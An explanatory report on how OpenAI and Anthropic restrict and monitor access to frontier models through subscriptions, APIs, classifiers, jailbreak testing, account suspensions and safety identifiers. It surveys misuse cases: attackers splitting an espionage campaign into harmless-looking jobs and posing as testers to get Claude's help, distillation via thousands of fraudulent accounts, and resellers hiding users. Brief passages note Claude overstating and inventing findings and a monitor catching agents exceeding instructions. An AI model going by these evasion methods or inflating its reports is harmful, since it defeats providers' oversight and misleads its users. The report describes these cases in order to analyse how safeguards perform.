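Subscribers could send their own prompts to GPT-5.5 from other software before the API opened. *A pelican for GPT-5.5 via the semi-official Codex backdoor API* (Willison, 2026) describes how Willison did this on launch day. He tests new models by asking for a drawing of a pelican on a bicycle, and he prefers to use an API because ChatGPT and coding agents add hidden system prompts.

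The command-line version of Codex is open source. Willison had Claude Code study its code, work out how it stored login tokens, and write a plugin for LLM, his command-line tool. Once a user with a paid OpenAI plan has logged in to Codex, the plugin uses the stored login to send any prompt to the model. The user can also attach images, connect tools and set the reasoning effort, much as with an API. Willison (2025) had used a similar method the previous November to reach GPT-5-Codex-Mini, a smaller model that OpenAI had also released in Codex before the API.

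OpenAI knew that people used subscriptions in this way. On 30 March, OpenAI employee Romain Huet wrote that people should be able to use their ChatGPT subscription "wherever they like", and named several other companies' tools, including Claude Code. Another employee, Peter Steinberger, told a developer who asked about the server address behind Codex that OpenAI subscriptions were "officially supported". OpenAI had therefore already allowed this use when it announced that the API needed different safeguards, although Huet's post came more than three weeks before GPT-5.5 and did not approve early access to that model in particular.

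This is consistent with the announcement, because a plugin user still had a paid account that OpenAI could monitor and close. The plugin removed the sandbox and the rest of the Codex software. If OpenAI was content with that, it presumably cared more about who was sending the requests than about which program they used. So the delay kept GPT-5.5 away from companies that serve many unidentified end users, but did little to stop an individual subscriber from writing a script that used it.

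Account checks become less useful when people share or combine accounts. *The Codex Subscription API* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a growing set of tools built on the Codex login, from simple plugins to "account-pool proxies". Such a proxy presumably spreads one person's requests over several subscriptions, so OpenAI would see only part of that person's activity in each account.

### Anthropic's limits on Claude subscriptions

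Anthropic was stricter that spring about how subscribers could use their plans. Many had connected their Claude plans to OpenClaw, an open-source agent that Steinberger created before he joined OpenAI in February 2026. From 4 April, Anthropic's Pro and Max plans no longer covered use through OpenClaw, and the company was extending the rule to other outside tools.

Subscribers could still use Claude in OpenClaw if they paid for it separately. According to TechRadar's *Bad news Claude users*, they could pay through pay-as-you-go billing, prepaid bundles or the API, and Anthropic gave them a one-time credit equal to their monthly subscription price. The Next Web (2026) reported that some users faced costs up to 50 times higher than before.

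The dispute was mostly about money. An agent can run all day without the pauses people take to read answers, and The Decoder concluded that flat-rate plans could not support such constant use. OpenAI had the same problem in principle, but Willison thought the company saw a chance to win developers' goodwill by welcoming OpenClaw after Anthropic had blocked it.

Anthropic later announced a compromise. According to the code editor company Zed, from 15 June subscriptions would include a separate monthly credit for outside tools and automated use, worth $20, $100 or $200 depending on the plan. Once the credit ran out, users would pay API prices. The credit would also cover scripts that ran Anthropic's own Claude Code unattended, so the terms depended partly on whether use was interactive or automated, as well as on whose tool it was.

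### A subscription login and an API key compared

Price is the most visible difference. A ChatGPT Plus subscriber pays $20 a month and can use Codex up to a limit over a rolling five-hour window. In April 2026 OpenAI added a $100-a-month Pro plan with higher limits. An API customer pays for every token, and GPT-5.5 cost $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens.

Using Codex through a subscription can cost much less than paying API prices. In August, Willison (2026) had Codex spend 52 minutes building a game under his monthly subscription. A cost-tracking tool estimated that the session would have cost $23.28 at API prices, more than a month of Plus. Codex produced only 148,000 output tokens, but it processed 32.5 million cached tokens, which are text the model had already read and which OpenAI charges for at a lower rate. API prices differ from OpenAI's costs, so the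 example does not prove that the company lost money on the session.

Access through a login is not always sold for a flat fee. Vaughan lists business seats without rate limits, which have no monthly charge, and the employer pays for the tokens used.

The legal terms depend on the type of account as well as the login. According to OpenAI's *Using Codex with your ChatGPT plan*, the ChatGPT terms of use and privacy policy apply to people who sign in with a personal account. OpenAI's services agreement for organisations covers business users and API customers. Someone who moves a personal project from a ChatGPT login to an API key therefore changes contracts, but a company that does the same may not.

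Subscribers get new models sooner but can also lose old ones sooner. Later in 2026, OpenAI removed GPT-5.4 from Codex for people who signed in with ChatGPT, while those with an API key could still use it, according to OpenAI's *Codex rate card*. An API key is therefore the better choice for a company that has tested its software with one model and does not want to switch.

The number of people sharing a login matters more for monitoring than the login method. OpenAI can link the requests of a programmer working alone to one customer under either method, but a start-up's API key may carry requests from 10,000 people. In June 2026 OpenAI gave API customers a dashboard that shows blocked requests by safety identifier, so a start-up that sends these identifiers can find which user made a blocked request.

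## How OpenAI checks for misuse in the API and in Codex

When OpenAI released GPT-5.5, it said the API needed different safeguards, but its later documents describe many of the same checks in ChatGPT, Codex and the API. The main difference is whom OpenAI can act against when a check finds something, because many people may share one API key.

The checks concentrate on two areas, cybersecurity and biological or chemical weapons, in which OpenAI rates its strongest models High or Critical.

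### From refusal to suspension

The first barrier to misuse is the model's training. OpenAI trains its models to refuse requests such as one for help breaking into another company's billing system, even when the user tries a *jailbreak*, a prompt written to get round the refusals. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of a set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship model in July 2026. A low score for Sol was to be expected, because OpenAI had instructed other models to write these prompts to defeat earlier GPT models. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training, which makes it less likely that Astra had simply learned the attacks.

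If the model starts to answer, classifiers check the conversation. A fast classifier checks whether the text touches on either of the two sensitive areas, and most conversations presumably get no further checks. OpenAI added *activation classifiers* for higher-risk uses with GPT-5.6. These monitor the model's internal calculations for patterns that suggest it is about to write harmful text.

When a classifier flags a conversation, a slower reasoning model reads it and decides where the answer falls in OpenAI's list of threats. In higher-risk cases, the system may pause the answer during this review, according to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026). The user sees a delay, then either the rest of the answer or a block. This stage blocks more than the model itself refuses, including some help that both defenders and attackers want, such as large automated searches for software flaws, unless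 the user belongs to a trusted-access programme.

Some misuse is visible only across conversations, so OpenAI also tracks signals from each account. An account that passes a threshold may get a deeper automated review and sometimes a human one. The penalties range from extra monitoring to a ban. OpenAI may also invite the user to apply for trusted access, or block only the user's access to advanced cyber or biology abilities.

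Astra's refusals also depend on the account. OpenAI trained the model with a second, stricter setting for accounts that it considers higher-risk. Under this setting, Astra refuses most of the dual-use cybersecurity help that it would normally give. Two people who send Astra the same prompt through the same channel can therefore get different answers.

### Codex and the API compared

OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, a guide for API customers, says that the API's safeguards differ from those in Codex. They differ most clearly in what happens after a safeguard flags possible misuse.

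| | Codex with a ChatGPT login | API |
|---|---|---|
| Whom OpenAI can act against | The account holder | The customer's whole organisation, or one end user if the customer sends safety identifiers |
| Activity that counts | The account's recent use of Codex and ChatGPT | The organisation's traffic, or one end user's |
| What happens after an alarm | A notice of an extra check, then the answer or a block; sometimes an offer to retry on a weaker model | A slower response or an error code |
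| What happens after repeated alarms | Extra checks on every request for a time; possible loss of access | Temporary suspension of the end user or the organisation |
| If an agent seems to exceed its instructions | The user can often review its actions and continue | The conversation ends, or the customer only gets an alert |

Codex's first safeguard of this kind switched users to another model without asking them. After GPT-5.3-Codex launched in February 2026, automated monitors sent high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, which was less capable at cyber tasks. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, affected accounts could regain access to GPT-5.3-Codex by joining Trusted Access for Cyber. At first, only a test version of the command-line tool showed a notice of the switch. In the forum thread *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026), a subscriber wrote that Codex had suddenly become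 slower and felt different on 12 February, then turned on Codex's logs and found that GPT-5.2 was replying.

OpenAI changed this arrangement with GPT-5.6. Codex showed a message saying that an extra check was running, and could offer to retry the request on GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest and fastest model of that generation. In June, OpenAI promised that Codex would not silently switch models "through this control".

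That promise covers only the retry button. In July, *Guardian false positive crisis* (Vaughan, 2026) still described automatic rerouting from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-5.2. However, Astra's system card does not list this among the measures against flagged accounts, so rerouting has probably ended for the newest models.

If suspicious cyber activity in an API customer's traffic passes a threshold, OpenAI may temporarily withdraw the customer's access to the models it rates High or Critical. Requests to those models then return the error code `cyber_policy`.

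Customers with zero data retention can also get this error for a single suspicious request, presumably because OpenAI has no stored conversations to check for a pattern later. The error can arrive partway through an answer, so the customer's software must be able to stop there. The system card describes real-time blocking in all conversations, so the treatment of these customers may differ only in degree.

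The last row of the table describes a separate monitor, which OpenAI introduced outside the company with Astra. It looks for mistakes by the agent, such as deleting files the user wanted to keep, rather than misuse by the user. OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?* explains that users can sometimes read what the monitor found and let the task continue, but that a conversation stopped in the API cannot resume. The monitor runs at the same time as the agent, so a harmful action may already be complete when the monitor flags it.

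In the API, this monitor can stop a task only if the customer's software uses certain features that link the task's steps, so that OpenAI can follow it. If each request arrives on its own, the monitor can alert the customer but cannot stop the agent, according to OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*. The monitor does not cover the older Chat Completions API, because Astra cannot reason and use tools at the same time there.

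### One hostile user among 10,000

Suppose the start-up with the code-review service now has 10,000 users who each send 20 requests a day. Another person joins and sends 200 a day, looking for ways into other people's systems. Assume that OpenAI's classifiers flag 80% of the hostile requests and mistakenly flag one in 1,000 of the others. These rates are invented to make the arithmetic easy.

OpenAI would then see about 360 flagged requests a day, less than 0.2% of the start-up's traffic. Of these, 160 would be correctly flagged and 200 would be false positives. Without safety identifiers, OpenAI can trace them only to the start-up. It may be able to read the requests, but it can't reliably tell whether the 160 correctly flagged ones came from one person or as many as 160.

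With identifiers, the pattern is obvious. One code has 160 flags a day, while a typical user has one every 50 days.

The identifiers also determine who loses access. Without them, OpenAI may suspend the whole organisation, so 10,000 other users could lose the service because of one person. The start-up might be able to keep running on a weaker model, since the suspension covers only models rated High or Critical. With identifiers, OpenAI may suspend only the hostile user, after human review and warnings. A customer that thinks a suspension is mistaken can ask OpenAI support to restore access before a seven-day period ends.

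OpenAI introduced biology and chemistry checks with GPT-5. If an organisation repeatedly reaches a high risk threshold, OpenAI first returns an error and emails the organisation a warning. If the requests continue, usually for more than seven days, OpenAI ends the organisation's access to the model. For a single suspicious end user, OpenAI may first delay answers while it runs more checks. If it is highly confident of a violation, it blocks that user's identifier, and it says that it cannot currently reverse the block.

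In the forum thread *API Policy Violation Warning*, a developer whose app had thousands of public users described a similar problem after receiving a warning from OpenAI. The app did not run every message through OpenAI's moderation service because that would have slowed it down. The developer thought it might take more than 14 days to find the cause, fix it and release an update, and feared losing custom-trained models. Another developer suggested attaching a code for each user, through the field that safety identifiers later replaced. A customer that adds identifiers only after a biology warning could miss a seven-day deadline if its update takes as long.

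Identifiers are easy to add, but they are optional, and OpenAI depends on the customer to give each person one stable code and attach it to every request. For visitors who have not logged in, OpenAI's *How to Incorporate a Safety Identifier* suggests a session ID, which identifies a visit rather than a person. A blocked user may also open a new account with the same product. OpenAI asks customers to prevent this because it usually cannot recognise the person on its own.

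Identifiers therefore work best with honest and competent customers. The threat to suspend a whole organisation gives those customers a good reason to use identifiers, but it does little to deter a customer who is the attacker, as in the espionage and resale cases that companies have reported. Even with identifiers, a whole organisation can lose access after repeated violations by its users.

### How much the checks catch

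OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the classifiers and reasoning model used with GPT-5.6 caught 94.8% of the dangerous biology cases and 80.6% of the cyber cases in a deliberately difficult test set. The cyber rate fell to 74.9% when the system checked only the request, rather than both the request and the answer.

The checks miss one cyber case in five, but OpenAI argues that a single miss matters little. A serious attack takes dozens or hundreds of exchanges with the model, so an attacker has to get past the checks many times. If misses were independent, the chance of getting five requests through in a row would be about 1 in 3,600.

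The misses are not independent, though, because a *universal jailbreak* works on many different requests without fresh effort. Someone who has one may get through every time. OpenAI therefore used more than 700,000 GPU-hours on automated searches for universal jailbreaks before releasing GPT-5.6. With blocking off, the best one it found let an attacker complete 83.0% of a set of software-vulnerability tasks, almost the same as the model's normal score. With blocking on, the figure was 10%. It fell to zero after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, though by then OpenAI already knew about this jailbreak. The outer checks thus provided nearly all of the protection against this attack.

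The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, found universal cyber jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of its testing, often within hours. Its testers could see the classifiers' decisions and the exact wording of OpenAI's policies, which real attackers cannot. OpenAI worked to fix these jailbreaks before launch, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

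Results for Astra were better. Four private testing companies found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria, although OpenAI's own searches found new ones, which it then addressed. The detection rates for GPT-5.6 are therefore a reasonable guide to how the system handles difficult but ordinary misuse, but they are probably too optimistic for a skilled attacker with time to prepare.

SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, has used its BioTIER test to measure how often models with their safeguards in place refuse dangerous biology requests and how often they answer harmless ones.

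| | Dangerous requests refused | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 66.2% | 99% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.9% | 95.3% |

Astra missed about half as many dangerous requests as Sol but blocked almost five times as many harmless ones. It still fell short of the best models on this test, which refuse more than 90% of high-risk requests, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*.

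### False alarms in security and biology

SecureBio's figures come from a test set, so they do not measure how often the checks interrupt legitimate users. OpenAI says only that it expects its API cyber checks to affect a small portion of traffic. It also reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models, which could mean that they stop many more attacks, raise many more false alarms, or both. OpenAI said it offers the retry option in ChatGPT and Codex because the safeguards burden harmless users.

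False alarms are hard to avoid in security work because finding a flaw to fix it looks much like finding one to exploit it. Vaughan describes false alarms in Codex that clustered in particular fields of software development. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it intended in the long run. It warned that they might interrupt long-running agents, as well as tasks with no obvious link to cybersecurity.

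The cheaper models have checks too. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, a news article on the model's preview, argued that these checks would make work harder for developers of high-volume services, who might now face refusals and delays when checking code or laboratory results. But Luna has no activation classifiers, so its users should see fewer pauses.

Biologists describe similar problems in the forum thread *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*. One left Codex running on a research task overnight before a deadline, and it stopped with a biology warning. A virologist in Taiwan asked whether the acidity inside a cell changes while an enterovirus replicates, and was blocked. Someone else could not get help proofreading a finished manuscript. These complaints come from people who chose to post, and nobody outside OpenAI can check the full conversations, but they show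 that the checks affect much more than weapons work.

A diabetes researcher in the same thread complained that Astra paused for extra thought on every turn. The account-level checks may explain this. With GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, the middle model of that generation, a run of risky-looking requests could trigger extra checks on all the account's requests, even those unrelated to biology or security. The checks ended once recent activity looked normal, but new alarms extended them. A scientist whose daily work looks risky could therefore stay under these checks for a long time.

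Users have few ways to correct a mistake by these checks. They can rate a response as bad, but this does not immediately lift the account-level checks. If the system repeatedly blocks legitimate work, OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* advises them to send support the exact message, the time and a short description of the task. Trusted access is meant as the longer-term remedy. Individual security professionals can verify their identity and apply, but the biology programme accepts only researchers at approved organisations. Several people in the thread worked at universities but used personal accounts, so they could not join. A doctoral student in immunology, who had already given OpenAI proof of identity, proposed that it verify individual biologists every year from their transcripts, grants and publications.

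## Espionage, copying and resale through developer access

Safety identifiers and warning emails depend on a customer who wants to keep bad users out. In the cases Anthropic disclosed in 2025 and 2026, the account holder was often the attacker, or a middleman who did not want to know what the customers were doing. Anthropic then had to work out from the traffic who was behind an account and what they wanted.

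### The espionage campaign in Claude Code

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code to break into organisations' networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

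The operators had written their own software around Claude Code. A person chose the target, and the software split the attack into small technical jobs and handed them to separate instances of Claude. Each job looked legitimate by itself. The operators also posed as security firm staff testing defences, which was enough to get Claude to help.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. It inferred this from the pattern and speed of the requests, which at times came several per second, faster than a person could type. Human operators approved the main steps, such as the move from looking for weaknesses to exploiting them. In one sequence Anthropic describes, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. The estimate doesn't measure the quality of the work. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, such as passwords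 that did not work, so the operators had to check its results.

Anthropic could see much of this attack because many of the commands and some of the stolen data passed through Claude, but at first it did not see that the jobs were connected. The sustained activity eventually triggered detection, and Anthropic then spent ten days mapping the campaign and banning accounts as it found them.

Anthropic gives no start date for the campaign, so it is hard to tell how late it noticed. By the time the bans were complete, the group had entered several networks, and there was evidence that it had handed its access to other teams, which may not have needed Claude. Anthropic later improved its cyber classifiers and began building prototypes to detect autonomous attacks early, which suggests that it too thought it had noticed late. It does not say whether the operators used subscriptions or API keys,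 so the case is evidence about coding agents but not about how the two kinds of login differ.

Outsiders had little evidence to check this account against. The report names no victims and lists no *indicators of compromise*, technical traces such as server addresses that other defenders can look for in their own records. According to AI CERTs, a certification company, some researchers urged caution because there had been little independent validation. MITRE, a non-profit that keeps a widely used catalogue of attacks, includes the campaign but describes the group as only "likely" linked to China.

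The criticism weakens the attribution and the 80–90% figure more than it weakens the basic account of the attack. Other companies have since seen similar attacks. Johnson (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* that Eric Loui, an analyst at the security company CrowdStrike, described one on a healthcare organisation in Argentina. An AI agent with very basic instructions found and exploited a weakness within 90 minutes. That makes the automation plausible but doesn't confirm what this particular group did. Anthropic's next big threat report, in September 2026, did publish indicators for several cases.

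### Copying Claude through thousands of accounts

*Distillation* means training a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI developers of distilling Claude without permission. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the accounts broke its regional rules as well as its terms of service.

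| Company | Exchanges | What it was trying to copy | What linked the accounts to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, uncontroversial replies to politically sensitive questions | Details attached to the requests, which led to individual researchers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Work as an agent, coding, data analysis, computer vision | Details that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
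| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding as an agent, use of tools | Details of the requests and servers, and timing that fitted the company's public product plans |

A single request reveals almost nothing about the sender's purpose. Anthropic's example is a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full, which many honest customers might also send. The accounts were not especially busy, averaging fewer than 700 exchanges each. A classifier for dangerous content would find none in these requests, and the history of any one account would look ordinary.

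Anthropic therefore had to compare accounts. The suspicious pattern was tens of thousands of variations on one prompt, all aimed at the same narrow skill and spread over hundreds of accounts. DeepSeek's accounts also shared payment methods and synchronized their traffic. In some cases, other companies had seen the same people on their platforms.

Anthropic caught MiniMax while the campaign was still running and before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. The detection was early only relative to MiniMax's release, since MiniMax collected over 13 million exchanges in all. Anthropic gives no start dates for any of the three campaigns.

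The announcement includes no reply from the accused companies, and it omits the account records behind Anthropic's conclusions, so outsiders can't test the attribution. Anthropic also has an interest in the matter, since the three companies are competitors and it uses the case to argue for US export controls on chips, which it already supported. None of this shows that the accusation is wrong. DeepSeek, probably the best known of the three, accounted for less than 1% of the exchanges, so a headline that names the three together is misleading about who did most of the copying.

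Bans did not end the practice. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the September report, describes further campaigns by seven Chinese developers. The largest was Alibaba's, with more than 151 million exchanges between May and July, about nine times the total Anthropic announced in February. Better detection may explain part of that increase. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign ran at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another, which shows how little a ban hinders an organisation that can get new accounts in bulk.

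According to Anthropic, Moonshot also used such accounts to silently forward some of its own customers' requests to Claude, and it displayed the answers as if its Kimi model had written them. Over ten days it sent almost 300,000 requests this way through 5,380 accounts, or about 55 per account, and it saved at least some of the exchanges for training. Those customers had never chosen Claude, and some of their requests contained sensitive information.

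### How a reseller hides the user

The networks that Anthropic describes belong to a wider trade in unofficial access. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) call services that sell such access *shadow APIs*. They searched the published code of academic papers and found 17 of them in use across 187 papers. Many buyers were evidently researchers with ordinary reasons, such as high official prices or living in a country where the provider does not sell. Individuals with no verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17 services, and four services had closed by the time the study was written up.

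A programmer who buys credit from one of these resellers receives a key issued by the reseller and a web address, and puts both into software written for OpenAI's API. Each request goes to the reseller's server, which replaces the programmer's key with one from an account the reseller controls and passes the request on. OpenAI sees the reseller's account, payment details and server address. The answer returns by the same path. Eleven of the 17 services ran on free software, either OneAPI or a program derived from it, which manages keys and routes requests to many companies' models.

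The provider still receives the whole prompt, so it can refuse or block a dangerous request, but it can't ban the person who wrote it. A reseller can also hide any pattern by spreading each customer's requests over many accounts. One network described in Anthropic's February announcement ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests. Intezer's *How attackers are gaining access to LLM inference* describes a simpler arrangement, in which a middleman takes cryptocurrency without checking anyone's identity and uses it to fund a normal account. The provider will probably close the account once it detects abuse, but it has "no usable identity to pursue", and a new account is cheap.

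The reseller, by contrast, can read all of its users' exchanges with the model. Anthropic reports that some resellers save these exchanges without telling users and sell the transcripts to AI developers for distillation.

Buyers can't easily tell which model they are getting. They receive text and a label with a model's name, and the reseller controls both. The reseller can send the request to a cheaper model and keep the difference. Zhang and colleagues tested eight models on each of three services by *fingerprinting*, which means sending a standard set of questions and comparing the answers with those of known models. Of the 24 combinations, 11 failed the test. On two of the services, the model sold as GPT-5 most resembled GLM-4, a small Chinese model that anyone can download.

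In trials where the researchers knew which model was answering, the method was right 96% of the time. However, a match does not prove which model produced an answer, and the 11 failures may not all have been fraud. In four of them, the answers matched a larger or newer model from the same company, which a dishonest service would have little reason to supply. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the identity check on all three services, but its accuracy on medical exam questions fell from about 84% on Google's own API to about 37%. The researchers could not determine why.

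Criminals use this market too. On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the attackers were using automated frameworks, originally built for security testing, with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The NCSC added that none of the exploited weaknesses were new.

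That phrase covers two situations that are very different for a provider. Providers have no logs of an attacker who runs an open model, but they do log the activity of one who buys from a reseller, under someone else's name. Some buyers may not get the frontier model they think they paid for. The security company Rapid7 (2026) found that some services in the criminal market were little more than public models at inflated prices. The warning is therefore good evidence that attackers want resold access, but weaker evidence about how often they get the models they pay for.

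Criminals can also get access by stealing keys rather than buying from a reseller. Anthropic's September report describes criminals with suspected links to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding money. They took AI keys during break-ins at other companies and used one for roughly three weeks to attack further organisations, including a French retail chain. To the provider, such traffic appears to come from an established, paying customer. This is one of the few cases where the length of the misuse is known.

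### The Russian and Iranian campaigns in ChatGPT

People also misuse chat products. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (2026), published on 8 October, covers two influence campaigns, one from Russia and one from Iran, run by people with ChatGPT accounts. OpenAI banned the accounts but did not say how many, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* (2026).

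The Russian operators ran a fake research centre in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation in the region. Its local staff apparently did not know whom they were working for. The operators used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to their superiors and less often to produce fake material, according to KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). In one report, they claimed to have posed as an education authority in Peru and persuaded schools to hold events featuring Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis. A Peruvian outlet confirmed one such event, and a Polish member of the European Parliament responded publicly after a Polish news report about it.

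OpenAI could therefore read the operators' own descriptions of their plans and results, which Anthropic never had for its distillers. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, thought this use of AI as a shortcut had "helped get them caught". The descriptions were not always true. OpenAI could not corroborate all of them, and the operators had asked its models to find incidents they could take credit for.

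The Iranian operators used ChatGPT for the campaign itself, polishing articles about the US-Iran war under the names of seven invented journalists and drafting emails pitching the articles to real news outlets. OpenAI found almost 100 published articles, dated from July 2025 to October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). If the operators used ChatGPT from the start, they used it for about 15 months before the ban became public, so offering a model through a chat product does not guarantee that misuse is detected quickly.

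OpenAI also cannot reliably identify a user from a chat account. It does not allow access from Russia, but the Russian operators got around this by using VPNs, which disguise a user's location, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

### Channel or purpose?

The user's purpose seems to explain more of these differences than the channel does. The Russians revealed themselves because their superiors wanted reports. Anthropic saw something similar with a researcher who was redesigning toxins and used Claude to write quarterly progress reports. The researcher told Claude to keep the descriptions vague, but the projects were still described as part of a national research programme. People tend to explain their purpose when they ask for help with a report, but they don't need to when they ask for code.

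Spies and distillers are also harder to find outside a provider's own logs than propagandists are, because they publish nothing that would lead an investigator back to their accounts. Propaganda has to be published to work, and one of OpenAI's earlier investigations, disclosed in August 2026, began with AI-generated posts on social media.

The choice of channel depends partly on the purpose. Collecting 13 million answers requires software that can send the requests, while a memo can be written in a chat window. Even so, Moonshot spread its campaign over several kinds of account, which made it harder to detect.

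API access can hide harm that lies in the product built around the model. Anthropic found a studio in China that had built more than 20 dating apps and used Claude to play the people on them. In two weeks of April 2026, over 4,700 invented characters talked to at least 25,000 users, who had been promised real people and were paying for messages. The system prompt looked like that of an ordinary role-play app, and no exchange showed the payments or the deception. A customer could not have hidden the same business in the Claude app, where Anthropic controls the system prompt. API access also makes it easier to put a reseller between the provider and the user, as this studio did.

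A better test would compare the same kind of misuse, by similar people, in two channels. The cases in these reports can't be compared this way because they differ in almost every respect, including which company investigated them.

### The misuse that providers do not report

Providers can report only the misuse they catch, and they choose which cases to publish. Anthropic acknowledges that the cases in its September report "aren't typical misuse" and that it picked the most notable and novel ones. It has also analysed a broader set of 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Its automated safeguards and investigators had found all of them, so the set excludes anyone who evaded both.

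This makes trends hard to interpret. Mishcon de Reya, a law firm, noted an 8.6% fall in the use of Claude to improve phishing messages and took it as a sign that attackers had moved on to more serious uses. The figure would also fall if attackers had moved their phishing to open models, which are good enough for that work. The firm also warns that sophisticated attackers may avoid Anthropic's monitoring, so the data probably understates what they do. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) reports that open models are approaching the leading companies' models in cyber ability, so the gap between the data and actual misuse may be growing.

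Each provider also sees only part of an operation. OpenAI observed in February 2026 that attackers may use different models at different stages of an attack. The dating-app studio used Claude for conversation and other companies' models for pictures and short replies, so no single provider's logs showed the whole scheme. Sharing information between companies helps, and both OpenAI and Anthropic say they do it.

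Anthropic came closer to a representative sample when it examined 30 days of activity associated with hostile states' institutions. It found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Because the search also counted harmless work, it gives a rough idea of how much of the activity was harmful, unlike a collection of the worst cases. The search still depended on Anthropic recognising the institutions behind the accounts, and many of them used relays to hide.

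Outsiders sometimes find cases on their own. In August 2026, Fortune (2026) relayed a Reuters report that Russian-speaking criminals had used the coding assistant Cursor to break into a Belgian chemical company and six other firms that year. The information came from the security company Gambit Security, not from Cursor's owner or the developer of the underlying model. Such findings are a useful check on providers' reports because they do not depend on the provider noticing the misuse.

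## Claude Mythos Preview, an API model for about 50 organisations

Anthropic chose the customers for Claude Mythos Preview in advance, whereas in the espionage and copying cases it had sold access first and worked out later who was using it. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that the model, its strongest yet, could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and that the company did not plan a general release. Selected organisations would use the model to look for flaws in their own software and in open-source code, under a programme called Project Glasswing.

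Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists 12 founding partners, including Anthropic itself. The others are three cloud companies (Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services), two chip makers (NVIDIA and Broadcom), two security companies (Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike), Apple, the network equipment maker Cisco, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access to the model.

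Participants could reach the model through the Claude API, Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud's Vertex AI or Microsoft Foundry. Anthropic did not offer it in the Claude app. The cloud platforms also restricted access. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026), the model was available in a single US region and only to organisations on an allow-list, which Amazon's account teams contacted directly.

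The price was $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, which was five times what OpenAI charged for GPT-5.5 input later that month and about four times what it charged for output. Participants did not have to pay this at first, because Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits for the preview. Internet Governance Project's *AI Project Glasswing and the changing institutional economics of bugs* (2026) gives the cost of scanning all of OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, as less than $20,000 for a thousand runs. At that rate, the full $100 million would pay for at least 5,000 such scans.

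### The case for letting defenders go first

The OpenBSD scan found a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. Anthropic reported the flaw, and the maintainers fixed it before the announcement.

Project Glasswing applied the same reasoning to much of the world's important software. Anthropic expected other developers to have similar models within 6 to 18 months, and feared that some would release them without adequate safeguards. Until then, defenders could find flaws that attackers could not. Starting with large vendors made sense because a fix to a widely used product protects everyone who installs it.

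The Internet Governance Project gives another reason to favour the owners of the code. In a test on 63 real software crashes, around 20% of even the best AI agent's patches passed every automated check but were wrong. Some hid the symptom of a flaw without removing its cause. Apple's engineers are much better placed than an outsider to notice such a mistake in macOS.

The argument depends on defenders writing patches and users installing them before attackers get equally capable tools, since finding a flaw protects nobody until it is fixed. It also assumes that the attackers' models will mostly find the same flaws as Mythos Preview did, which nobody could know in April.

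### Far more flaws found than fixed

In an update on 22 May, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reported that its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 two versions earlier.

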